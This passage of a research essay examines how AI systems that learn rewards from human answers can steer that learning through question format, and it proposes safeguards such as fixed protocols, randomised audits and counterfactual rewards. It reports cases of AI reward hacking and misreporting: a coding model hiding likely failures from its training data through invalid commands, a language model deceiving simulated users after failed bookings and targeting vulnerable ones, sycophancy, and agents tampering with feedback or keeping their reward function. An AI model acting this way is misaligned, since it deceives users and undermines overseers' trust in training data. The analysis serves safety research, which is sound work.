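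The definition is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, imagines an AI system that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. If the system writes one of these words on the ground and then treats it as an instruction, that counts as a learning process under the definition, though a very bad one.

A policy is the system's plan for choosing actions. Each policy makes some histories more likely than others, so it leads to an average reward function, in which every possible reward function is weighted by the chance of ending up with it. The process is unriggable if, at every point in the history, all policies lead to the same average, and riggable otherwise.

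A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. A fixed rule η must link each possible environment μ to a reward function, or to odds over several, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The sum runs over all the environments, and ξ stands for the system's beliefs before it acts.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a child deciding between banking and medicine. She asks one parent and accepts the answer as final.

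| What the child believes | Chance of banking if she asks her mother | Chance if she asks her father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, with even odds on either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent has even odds of naming either career, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

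The procedure is the same in every row, and only her beliefs differ. If her parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. If she knows that they disagree and what each will say, she picks her career by picking whom to ask. If their answers are independent, she can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask, but still no fact about the family settles her career. For example, if her mother would say banker and her father doctor, her career depends on which of them she asks.

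An unriggable learning process can still produce very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an AI system plays in a game of chess, and the system earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns the point by losing, which is far easier than winning. The process is unriggable because the system has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged but reverses the link between the system's side and its reward.

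Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, one can build from any unriggable process an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and therefore the same best policy. The best policy for an uninfluenceable process built from the chess example would still include the swap, so meeting the formal condition does not guarantee good behaviour.

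A system with a riggable process may even accept a sure loss. Suppose banking is worth 10 points to the child and medicine is worth 1. She knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, and she loses a point for asking her mother, whichever career she ends up with. She gets 10 − 1 = 9 points by asking her mother and 1 by asking her father, so she asks her mother. Yet under either reward alone, asking her father would have been a point better.

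Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy is sure to do better according to every reward function the process could select. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled, preserving weighted averages, so that the best policy makes this sacrifice. With an unriggable process, the best policy never does. A system with a riggable process may not make the sacrifice either, since rigging may not be worthwhile under the rewards it actually has.

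### Asking for a price at a loss

Two question formats can replace the two parents. Suppose a system asks one person about an H bet and an L bet, and her answer settles which reward function it gets. The system can earn 10 points if she ranks the L bet higher, but only 1 if she ranks the H bet higher. These values are invented, but the chances of each answer come from the 1990 experiments, in which people chose the H bet 74% of the time and priced it higher 34% of the time.

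| Question | Calculation | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Which bet would you choose? | 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 10 | 3.34 |
| What is each bet worth to you? | 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 10 | 6.94 |
| The pricing question, with a penalty of 1 | 6.94 − 1 | 5.94 |

The system gets the most points by asking for prices, even if doing so carries a one-point penalty under either reward, perhaps because people take longer to answer. The advantage disappears only when the penalty reaches 3.6 points. With a one-point penalty, the system is certain to lose reward by asking for prices. It gets 9 points instead of 10 under the L reward, and 0 instead of 1 under the H reward.

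Asking more people makes the incentive stronger. If a hundred people answer and the majority decides, asking for choices will almost always give the system the H reward, and asking for prices the L reward. The difference in expected earnings grows from 3.6 to about 9.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses specially matched bets and invented payoffs. Comparing 10 points under one reward with 1 point under another also requires a common scale. A developer could rescale both rewards so that the system can earn at most 1 under either. Without a penalty, both formats would then be worth 1 and the system would gain nothing by steering, although the process would still be riggable. On real tasks, rescaling would require the developer to know how well the system could do under every reward it might learn, and this changes as the system improves.

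An auditor who sees only how often a system uses each format and records each preference could miss steering. Suppose the L reward is worth 10 points and the H reward 1 in half of the system's tasks, and these values are swapped in the other half. A system that picks formats at random earns 5.5 points on average. One that asks for prices when the L reward is worth more and for choices when the H reward is worth more earns 7.3. Both systems use the two formats equally often and record a preference for the L bet 46% of the time.

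### What the system has to know about people

A system that plans with a model of people can exploit a format effect only if the model includes it. Suppose the system assumes procedure invariance and assigns every format a 54% chance of favouring the H bet. It then values both questions at 5.14 points, so any penalty on pricing, however small, makes it ask for choices. The process is unriggable under the system's beliefs, as the child's is when she thinks her parents' answers are independent.

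In this case the designers' mistaken assumption protects them, and a planner with a more accurate model of people would be more dangerous. The problem arises when the planner can predict how a question's format affects the answer but the reward learner ignores that effect. Engineers who improve a system's predictions of human answers should therefore give the same knowledge to the part that interprets those answers.

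A system that learns by trial and error needs no such model. It only has to try both formats and repeat whichever led to more reward. With the invented payoffs, fifty tries of each format would typically show a difference of about four standard errors. But this works only if the later reward counts in training the part that asks the questions. If developers score each question by itself, for example on clarity, the system never learns that one format led to a higher reward.

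A system in ordinary use can learn to ask questions because asking increases its reward, as Composer did. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues report that it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less, and they changed the reward function.

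Composer also learned to keep failures out of its training data. Its developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid tool command, and it began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. They stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures. If developers discarded every "can't tell" answer, a system that wrote survey questions could similarly word them confusingly whenever a clear answer was likely to lower its reward. In both of the cases that Jackson and colleagues describe, Composer avoided penalties under an existing reward function rather than using its questions to obtain a different one.

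A system can also learn by trial and error which people to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The model already behaved well in nearly all the test situations before this training, and it explored only through random variation in its responses. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or act as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details.

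In therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users open to such influence. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved normally with almost everyone else. This shows that a learner can find a small group of exploitable users without any theory of what makes them exploitable. A learner that controlled question formats might likewise find the people whose answers shift the most. Other language models played the users, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward this kind of influence.

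Telling the system to find the accurate format and trust it may not help. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds two guards to the story of cake and death, one who lies and one who tells the truth. The AI system must work out which guard is truthful and adopt that guard's answer. If death is easier to deliver and the system is almost sure that the truthful guard will say "cake", it gains by never becoming completely sure. Similarly, a system told to trust the most accurate format could stop testing once the evidence began to point to the format that gives it a reward that is harder to earn.

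### Scoring the system on something else

Developers could score the system's questions by something other than what it earns under the learned reward. Agreement between annotators may appeal to them because it looks like a sign of good data. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen people would rank the options the same way, based on the earlier results for bets and road-safety programmes.

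| Subject | Choice | Alternative format |
|---|---|---|
| H bet or L bet | 62% | 55% (pricing) |
| Road programme X or Y | 56% | 92% (matching) |

A system that maximised agreement would ask people to choose between the bets and record a preference for the H bet. For the road programmes, it would ask for matching answers and record that almost everyone rejects the more expensive one. Its objective would determine what a transport ministry learned about the value of a life, even though that objective favours neither result in itself.

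User approval would favour formats that people like or find easy. Hu and colleagues cite a Netflix test in which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star one. Easy questions aren't necessarily worse, and having more people answer is a benefit. But with the road programmes, approval could favour the choice format, which hides the trade-off.

Approval can also affect how a system treats people more generally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Tests with a small number of users looked good before the release, although some expert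 testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The user tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so they were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Information gain looks safer, because the system is rewarded for reducing uncertainty, not for getting a particular answer. Robotics researchers often use it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to choose comparisons about the features that a person's demonstrations left unclear. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the criterion favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. But the system has to calculate the expected gain from a model of how people answer, and if that model is wrong, the system can become very confident in a wrong conclusion.

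Suppose a system wrongly assumes that prices and choices both reveal which of two bets people in general prefer, and that prices are right 90% of the time and choices 80%. If it starts with even odds, it expects 0.53 bits of information from a pricing answer and 0.28 from a choice, so it asks for prices. If seven out of ten people then price the L bet higher, it concludes that the odds are 6,561 to 1 that people prefer the L bet. If it had asked for choices and seven out of ten people had picked the H bet, it would have concluded that the odds were 256 to 1 for the H bet. The system gains nothing from either conclusion, but its guess about which format is more precise determines which one it reaches.

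Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied a related problem with robots that choose between kinds of feedback. Their model multiplies differences in reward by a number β, and a higher β means the person's behaviour follows the reward more closely. A robot that assumed people were good at giving demonstrations kept asking for them even when people were bad at it, and learned the reward poorly. A robot that estimated β from people's behaviour asked for comparisons instead and did better. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that the robot's confidence rises with its estimate of β, and recommend choosing a low estimate when unsure.

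A separate β for each format helps when one format is noisier than another. Lowering a format's β gives its answers less weight, but if the format systematically pushes answers towards the L bet, the system still counts them as weak evidence for the L bet.

Even a reasonable measure of uncertainty can favour one format for a bad reason. Ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about how good the items are on average. Learning that all the job applicants are strong reduces uncertainty about each of them but doesn't help an employer choose between them. Goldberger and Rudi point out that an algorithm rewarded for every such reduction would unfairly favour ratings. They admit making this mistake at first, and they designed their final objective to avoid it.

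Active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, can also do worse than asking questions at random. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tested this in simulations where the learner's model of moral preferences was wrong. The further the simulated person's preferences were from anything the model could represent, the worse active learning did compared with random questions. It might still reach the best answer its model allowed, but its questions became less informative because, unlike random questions, they were chosen using the wrong model.

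Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They consider a system that tries to maximise the reward people intend and uses human feedback only as evidence about that reward. Under certain assumptions, the system's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But the system never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data how that reward produces people's answers, and the designer has to specify this. If the designer assumes procedure invariance, the system will rely on a false assumption when it estimates how informative each format is, and it may ignore a correction that its model treats as uninformative.

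### Interfering with feedback or with people

Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when a system improperly influences how people train or update its reward function. In one example, a system moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is initially for collecting rocks, but its user wants diamonds. Visiting the user would correct the reward, but the system can also change its reward directly by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reinforcement learning system would use the tiles to make both objects rewarding, then collect both.

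It is debatable whether choosing a question format counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking a condition that a system's users rely on, whether or not the users have stated it. A system with permission to choose formats breaks no explicit rule. But if its developers trusted the data because they expected the format not to affect the ranking, a system that chooses formats for their effect on the ranking undermines the reason for that trust.

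Everitt and colleagues also discuss having a system judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by acquiring an easier one. The system may then have a reason to keep its current reward function. If it considers how an update would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If such a system chose its own questions, it would favour the formats most likely to confirm its existing ranking.

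Fixing the reward function doesn't protect people from influence either. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a system whose reward is always the amount its human teacher smiles. The system can't change that reward function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but it could still get more reward by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. User approval has the same weakness when developers set it as a fixed objective.

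*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what people want. In its model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his current values, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

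Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. A system that plans only one step ahead may use clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Similarly, if a system that chooses its questions accepts the drawbacks of an awkward format now to get an easier reward later, a short planning period makes steering less attractive, but it also leaves any later harm from a misleading record out of the system's planning.

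Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems and find problems with all of them. Judging everything by a person's final values leaves the system free to change those values. They consider standard RLHF for language models similar to this objective, because annotators judge responses after reading them. Judging everything by a person's initial values can lock those values in, and periodically retraining the reward model may not help if the person has come to endorse the locked-in state.

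One of their proposals allows influence only if every reward function the person might have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The case of Lichtenstein's student shows how restrictive this rule can be. If choosing and bidding put him in different states of mind, each with its own ranking, exchanging either bet for the other makes him worse off according to one of the rankings. A system that followed the rule would not have made the swap that contributed to his loss of 149 points, but it also would not have replaced the L bet with the H bet on the three occasions when he chose the H bet.

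## Safeguards against steering by question format

A system can use question format to steer the record of people's preferences only if four conditions hold: people's answers depend on the format, the learner ignores that dependence, the system controls the format, and the system gains from an easier reward. A safeguard that removes any one of these conditions stops this kind of steering. It doesn't settle which format should produce the record, so an arbitrary format can still determine what people appear to want.

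### Taking the format out of the system's hands

Before collecting any answers, developers can fix the whole protocol in writing: the formats, the share of questions each will get, the wording, the treatment of "can't tell" answers and the stopping point. The system then has no control over the format. Most RLHF already comes close to this because nearly all its questions are pairwise comparisons, though this is more from habit than caution. The rules for processing answers and stopping also matter, because a system that could discard undecided answers, or stop asking once the result was favorable, could steer without changing the format.

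A protocol that fixes both what is asked and how it is asked collects less information than one that adapts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review of RLHF, treats the collection of preference data as a sequential design problem, in which each answer helps decide which comparison to ask about next and which annotator to ask. Developers can keep much of this advantage by letting the system choose what to ask about while they decide how to ask. But the subject of a question can also influence people, as when an interviewer asks about theft and mentions only people who steal because they are hungry.

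If a system has to write its own questions, developers can separate the part that writes them from the part that benefits from the answers. They train the question-writing part on a score that excludes any reward the rest of the system later earns, so it has no incentive to prefer one answer over another. The support for this safeguard is mostly reasoning about incentives, along with some indirect evidence from the coding model Composer, which learned to ask clarifying questions because they helped it avoid penalties.

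If developers try ten versions of the asker and keep the one that leads to the best-performing product, they are still rewarding it for easy answers. The score that replaces the reward may also favour a format by accident. For the road programmes, for example, agreement between annotators would favour matching. Separation therefore works better with a fixed list of formats, but it does not protect against developers who themselves want a particular result.

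### What an audit would need

A third way to remove the system's control is to assign the format at random and log every question. The log should record the options, exact wording, format, order, time, respondent identifier and raw answer. Because the groups that get each format then differ only by chance, an auditor can compare their answers directly.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a change of format moves the share of people who favour an option from 50% to 60%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no shift exists. Each format then needs roughly

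n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

respondents, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that error rate and that power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 people per format will do. Larger effects are far cheaper to find. The 40-point gap between choosing and pricing bets would show up with about two dozen people per format, whereas a two-point shift would take about 9,800.

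This test shows whether the format matters, but not whether the system has exploited it. A system can use two formats equally often and still steer, by picking the format in each task that favours the answer with the larger reward. To detect this, the log must also record the reward the system would get for each possible answer. With the 1990 figures for bets, such a system would record the preference that earns it more reward 66% of the time in one half of its tasks and 74% in the other, or 70% overall. Randomly assigned formats would give 50%. If the system steered on only half its questions, the figure would be 60%, and the auditor would need about 390 of its questions and 390 with random formats to detect the difference.

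Existing datasets often lack the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that timestamps are often available, but that rater identifiers are unreliable and detailed task-assignment logs are often missing. Their untested hypothesis is that stress during the work changes what raters reward. If such changes are independent and centred on a stable preference, averaging removes them. But if shared strain pushes many raters' judgements the same way, neither averaging nor checking whether raters agree will help.

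A format audit should randomly assign question formats within each team. If the evening team gets all the rating questions and the morning team all the comparisons, nobody can separate the effect of the format from the effect of a long day. Assigning formats to whole teams also requires more people. With teams of 20 whose members' answers correlate at only 0.05, the audit needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many, or about 760 per format.

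A subtler weakness of randomising is that the average over formats is not neutral. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that splitting a referendum's wording evenly between two versions pulls the result towards one half. Suppose a measure needs two thirds to pass, and 50% of voters support it under one wording and 80% under the other. An even split gives 65%, so it fails. But if the second wording only moves people towards yes, then 50% support the measure under both wordings and 20% oppose it under both. Among the 70% of voters whom the wording doesn't sway, support is therefore 71%, which is enough to pass.

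Outsiders can audit only what developers disclose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) asked companies to tell the public or auditors how they select and train their evaluators. Lambert observes that OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out what the company wants its models to do, but that outsiders don't know how this translates into data collection. A list of the question formats and their proportions would be a small addition to such disclosures and would reveal few trade secrets.

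### Learning from a default question

Developers can also change what the system's reward depends on, rather than control what the system asks. In counterfactual learning, the answers people would have given under a default procedure determine the reward, regardless of what the system does. The system may still learn about the reward from the answers it obtains, but those answers no longer determine the reward.

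Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change its instructions, but an agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. This problem disappears if the agent is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

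Formally, they start from any learning process ρ and pick a default policy π. For each possible environment μ, the new rule gives a reward function R the probability

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

where the sum runs over all complete histories h. In words, one imagines the system following the default in that environment, lists the histories that could result, and uses the rewards that the original process would have assigned to them. The system's real actions appear nowhere on the right-hand side, which makes the process uninfluenceable.

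The rule removes the system's reason to ask for prices in the example with invented payoffs for the two bets. Without the rule, asking for prices earned the system 5.94 points even with a one-point penalty, while asking for choices earned 3.34. If the reward depends on what people would have chosen, asking for prices earns only 3.34 − 1 = 2.34 points.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, using a version of their example in which a child asks a parent about a career. The money is one square above the agent, the stethoscope one square below, the father one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. Reaching the money earns 10 points under the banker reward, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Every move costs 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and counts each reward at half weight if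 it visits neither. The counterfactual agent's default is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct for both agents. Both agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers repeated each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
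| Both doctor | Visits neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Even odds for each, independently | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Visits the mother and does as she says: 5.0 |
| Even odds, but they agree | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same: 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary agent's beliefs already imply that either parent would say "doctor". But until it asks, half of its reward is still for banking, so it avoids the question and takes the money. It values this plan at 4.9, which is half of 10 less a penalty of 0.1 for the move, while its true reward is −0.1. A system that chose survey questions could likewise avoid any subject on which it expected an inconvenient answer. An audit that compared the formats of the questions it did ask would not catch this.

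In the third row, the ordinary agent asks the father only because he is nearer. It does well when the parents agree, but when they disagree it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45.

These results show that the method works as designed in a world with 12 squares and two possible rewards, but not that it finds the right reward, because the designers stipulated that the mother is right. If they had made the father the default, the counterfactual agent in the first row would have gone to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Likewise, a learner whose default is choice and one whose default is matching would reach opposite conclusions about the road programmes, though neither could steer what it learned.

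The agents in the grid also had access to the possible answers and their probabilities. A real system would have to predict answers to a question that nobody had asked. Developers could approximate the method by having someone else ask a random sample of people the default question, then learning the reward only from their answers. The system would then not influence the sample, unless it was so widely used that it had already changed how people think about the subject.

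Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so a process that nobody can influence has to be worked out rigorously beforehand, including definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent" that the system can't reinterpret. A developer who expects to make mistakes may reasonably prefer to keep some ability to correct them and accept some risk of steering.

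### Who chooses the default

The choice of default format depends partly on why annotators' judgements count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own. If they extend the designers' judgements, the best format is the one that most reliably reproduces what the designers would say on reflection. If they provide evidence, the best format is the most accurate one, where accuracy can be checked. If they have authority, it is odd for the developer alone to pick the format, since that choice can overturn the annotators' verdict.

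Asking people which format should count doesn't settle the matter because, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, that choice is also made under particular conditions. Someone has to decide how to put the question, and if different versions produced conflicting answers, a further question would be needed about which version to trust. Their main example is a person who picks one option in advance and the other when the moment arrives. If she decides beforehand which of these choices should bind her, she is again choosing in advance, and whether to trust choices made in advance was the original dispute. Asking people about formats may still be worthwhile as consultation, but it can't provide a neutral starting point.

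### Keeping only the rankings that every format supports

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to rank options without choosing a question format. They define an ancillary condition as a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options or the default, that may affect what people choose but shouldn't affect the evaluation. One option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any ancillary condition. If her choices conflict, the options stay unranked. A system that follows this rule can't create a ranking just by picking the format that favours it.

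Bernheim and Rangel designed the rule for choices, and applying it to prices is a slight stretch, because someone who names a price hasn't turned anything down. Under this extension, Lichtenstein's student has no recorded preference between his two bets. In the 1990 data, the published percentages imply that about 29% of the answers favoured the H bet in both formats and 22% favoured the L bet in both. The remaining 49% conflicted, so the rule leaves about half the pairs unranked. A system acting for these people would need another way to decide, or would have to ask them each time.

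In return, the rule has two attractive properties, both of which Bernheim and Rangel prove. Its rankings never form a cycle, so a planner who follows them can't be led through a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with. It also ranks as many pairs as any rule can without declaring some of the conflicting choices wrong.

Sometimes that is sensible. By the strict rule, even the two dinnerware sets are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow planners to exclude situations in which people misunderstand what they are choosing between. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. The CD player prices given by people who saw only one player and didn't know the usual range of distortion would be a good candidate for exclusion. There is no similar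 reason to exclude any of the choices between the road programmes, so they stay unranked.

Excluding formats restores some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove, and adding them is also risky. Under this rule, adding a format can only remove rankings, so a system couldn't manufacture a preference for the L bet this way. But it could erase a preference for the H bet by finding an odd format in which people contradicted that preference. It would have an incentive to do so if unranked options left it free to do what was easiest. The list of formats therefore has to be fixed in advance here too.

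The rule is more useful when the range of disagreement is narrow. The woman from the earlier example thinks saving a life on the roads is worth between $300,000 and $1 million. Whatever question she answers, she will approve a programme that costs $100,000 per life and reject one that costs $2 million. The rule leaves only the programmes in between unranked. Bernheim and Rangel show that as such inconsistencies shrink, their rule converges on the standard one. A developer whose question formats produce nearly the same answers therefore loses little by using it.

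### People whose answers don't change

Goldin and Reck object that researchers usually observe each person under only one condition, which makes it hard to tell whose choices conflict. Asking everyone twice doesn't fully solve this, because the order of the questions may affect the answers. They also object that Bernheim and Rangel's rule provides no information about people whose answers conflict, who are the people the format affects.

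The method estimates what consistent people want from group totals alone. For example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Suppose customers are assigned to a policy at random, and making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. Then the 40% who agreed under the opt-in policy would also have agreed under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who refused under the opt-out policy would also have refused under the opt-in policy. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or about 53%, of them favour sharing their data.

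The 1990 experiments on bets allow a check of the method, because the same people both chose and priced. Using only the totals (74% for the H bet in choice and 34% in pricing), the method estimates that 60% of answers are consistent and that 57% of those favour the H bet. The individual answers show that about 51% are consistent and that about 57% of those favour the H bet. The method overestimates consistency because it assumes that nobody reverses in the unusual direction, whereas about 4% of answers did.

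Inferring everyone's preferences from those of the consistent people is harder. If the format pushes everybody the same way, the share of the whole population that prefers the H bet lies between 34% and 74%, so either bet could be the more popular one. Without that assumption, the range is 8% to 100%. The consistent people may also have different preferences from everyone else. In data on a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong link between how easily the default swayed employees and how much they wanted to enrol. And people can be consistent because they make the same mistake under every format, which the method would record as a preference.

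To learn what people whose answers follow the format prefer, they suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily the format sways people but not what they want. This would suit annotation well. A developer could randomly give some annotators more time per question. If fewer of them then followed the format, the developer could infer from the change in the totals what the newly consistent annotators preferred. This needs larger samples than an ordinary audit, and it assumes that time pressure doesn't change what people want. That is easier to believe about opting out of a data policy than about the price of a life, which an annotator may still be working out as she answers.

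### A separate weight for each format

A learner can also use every answer but interpret each one according to the format of the question. The reward model then accounts for how the format affects answers, so a system gains much less by switching formats.

For bets, an engineer could fit the two-exponent model, which gives the prize one weight in choice and another in pricing. If she finds weights of 0.9 for choice and 1.1 for pricing, her model predicts both kinds of answer, including the reversal between a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100.

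To act for someone, however, the system must use a single weight, and the data don't determine which one is right. Goldin and Reck make the same point about behavioural models in general. Conclusions about what people prefer often depend on a choice between rival models that are hard to distinguish using data, and sometimes even a complete model of behaviour isn't enough to recover preferences.

The weights are still useful when combined with Bernheim and Rangel's rule. If the L bet's prize were $60 instead of $100, the H bet would score higher with either weight, by 6.2 to 3.3 for choice and 9.8 to 7.5 for pricing. The system could then rank this pair without knowing which weight is right, and without having asked anyone about it in either format. It would leave a pair unranked only if the two weights produced different rankings. Outside information, such as how people feel about the outcome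 later, might help with those pairs.

The main drawback is that people have to judge some of the same options in more than one format. In simulations, a roughly correct model of a person's bias improved the learned reward, which supports the approach, but only for biases that the researchers had built in. A weight estimated on one topic may also fail on another, and probably would if carried over between bets and delayed payments. And if the model has a weight for "comparison" but none for how the comparison is worded, a system could still steer people's answers through the wording.

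### Helping people work out an answer

All these methods take people's answers as given. Another approach is to help people think, so that their answers depend less on the format. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose a "building code" for surveys. Like Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, they compare eliciting preferences to architecture, and they want surveys to meet standards that guard against known faults in how preferences are constructed. The right standards also depend on whether a survey is meant for design or prediction. A shop that wants to predict sales should ask in a way that resembles shopping, including the time pressure. A ministry designing a road programme should probably help people think through the trade-off first.

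There is some evidence that practice makes answers more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely found that practising on real trade-offs increased stability, and in later studies that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, did too. Annotators could likewise practise on hard pairs before their answers count. But their answers may be stable only because they remember them. If the practice pairs lead people towards a particular trade-off, the training entrenches that bias and makes it look like a settled view, so developers should at least vary the practice pairs at random.

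Helping people answer can also benefit the algorithm more than the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who trained people to judge delivery routes by a chosen rule, note that developers may prefer a rule because it makes the learning algorithm simpler or needs less data, even if another rule describes people better. Choosing a rule for these reasons is legitimate when everyone already knows what the points are worth. When the question is about values, developers who train people to answer in a convenient way should check that those people would still give the same answer for their own reasons.

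Developers could also show people that their answers conflict and let them revise. This treats respondents with some respect, and most of the men in Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment changed an answer when the experimenter went over the conflict with them. But the prompt can suggest which answer to change, as in "You chose the H bet, so would you like to lower your price for the L bet?" or "You put a higher price on the L bet, so would you like to change your choice?"

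In the 1990 data, 49% of answers conflicted. Suppose everyone who reversed agreed to revise. If 80% of them settled on the H bet, the final record would show 68% of people preferring it. If only 20% did, it would show 39%. Whoever writes the prompt might therefore control the result as effectively as whoever picks the format, and the final answers would all be consistent. A fairer prompt would show both answers side by side in random order, suggest no change and let people keep the conflict. Developers should also store the original answers so that an auditor can see which way people moved.

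Telling people more about how their answers will be used also has side effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Those answers may express how the annotators want the system to behave, but they don't answer the question of which response they like.

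### What environmental surveys can teach

Economists who value environmental damage have dealt with these problems for decades, because courts and agencies need figures for things that have no market price. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys could provide such figures. In 1993 the panel concluded that they could, with qualifications, and recommended that surveys ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, as in a referendum, rather than name the most they would pay. Voting is familiar and gives people less reason to exaggerate.

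Critics answered that people may vote yes to be agreeable, may treat the stated cost as a hint about what the programme is worth, and often value a small programme about as highly as a much larger one. The prominence effect is another concern, because a referendum is a choice and many people will regard the environment as more important than the money. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston and colleagues, 2017) gives broader recommendations and pays more attention to pretesting questionnaires and to whether people have a reason to answer truthfully.

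A public standard is useful even though the panel didn't discover the right format. In a damages case, the polluter gains from a low estimate and the government from a high one, and each could look for a question format that produces the estimate it wants. A common standard limits that freedom by binding both sides to the same format, whichever one it specifies. A standard for AI feedback could bind competing developers in the same way.

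D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, looking especially at how developers select and instruct raters. They conclude that current methods fall well short of established survey standards, including those for defining the population and for showing that a question measures what it is supposed to. They also find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a system reflects.

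The comparison with content moderation shows a limit to how far survey standards can help. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means and filter out or merge their disagreements. If a company wants raters to apply its rulebook and their verdicts change with the question format, the raters have misapplied the rules, and the company can correct this by checking the verdicts against the rulebook. It needs survey methods when it wants to know what people themselves prefer. If a company says it is measuring people's preferences but has raters apply its rules, it is hard to tell which standard to use.

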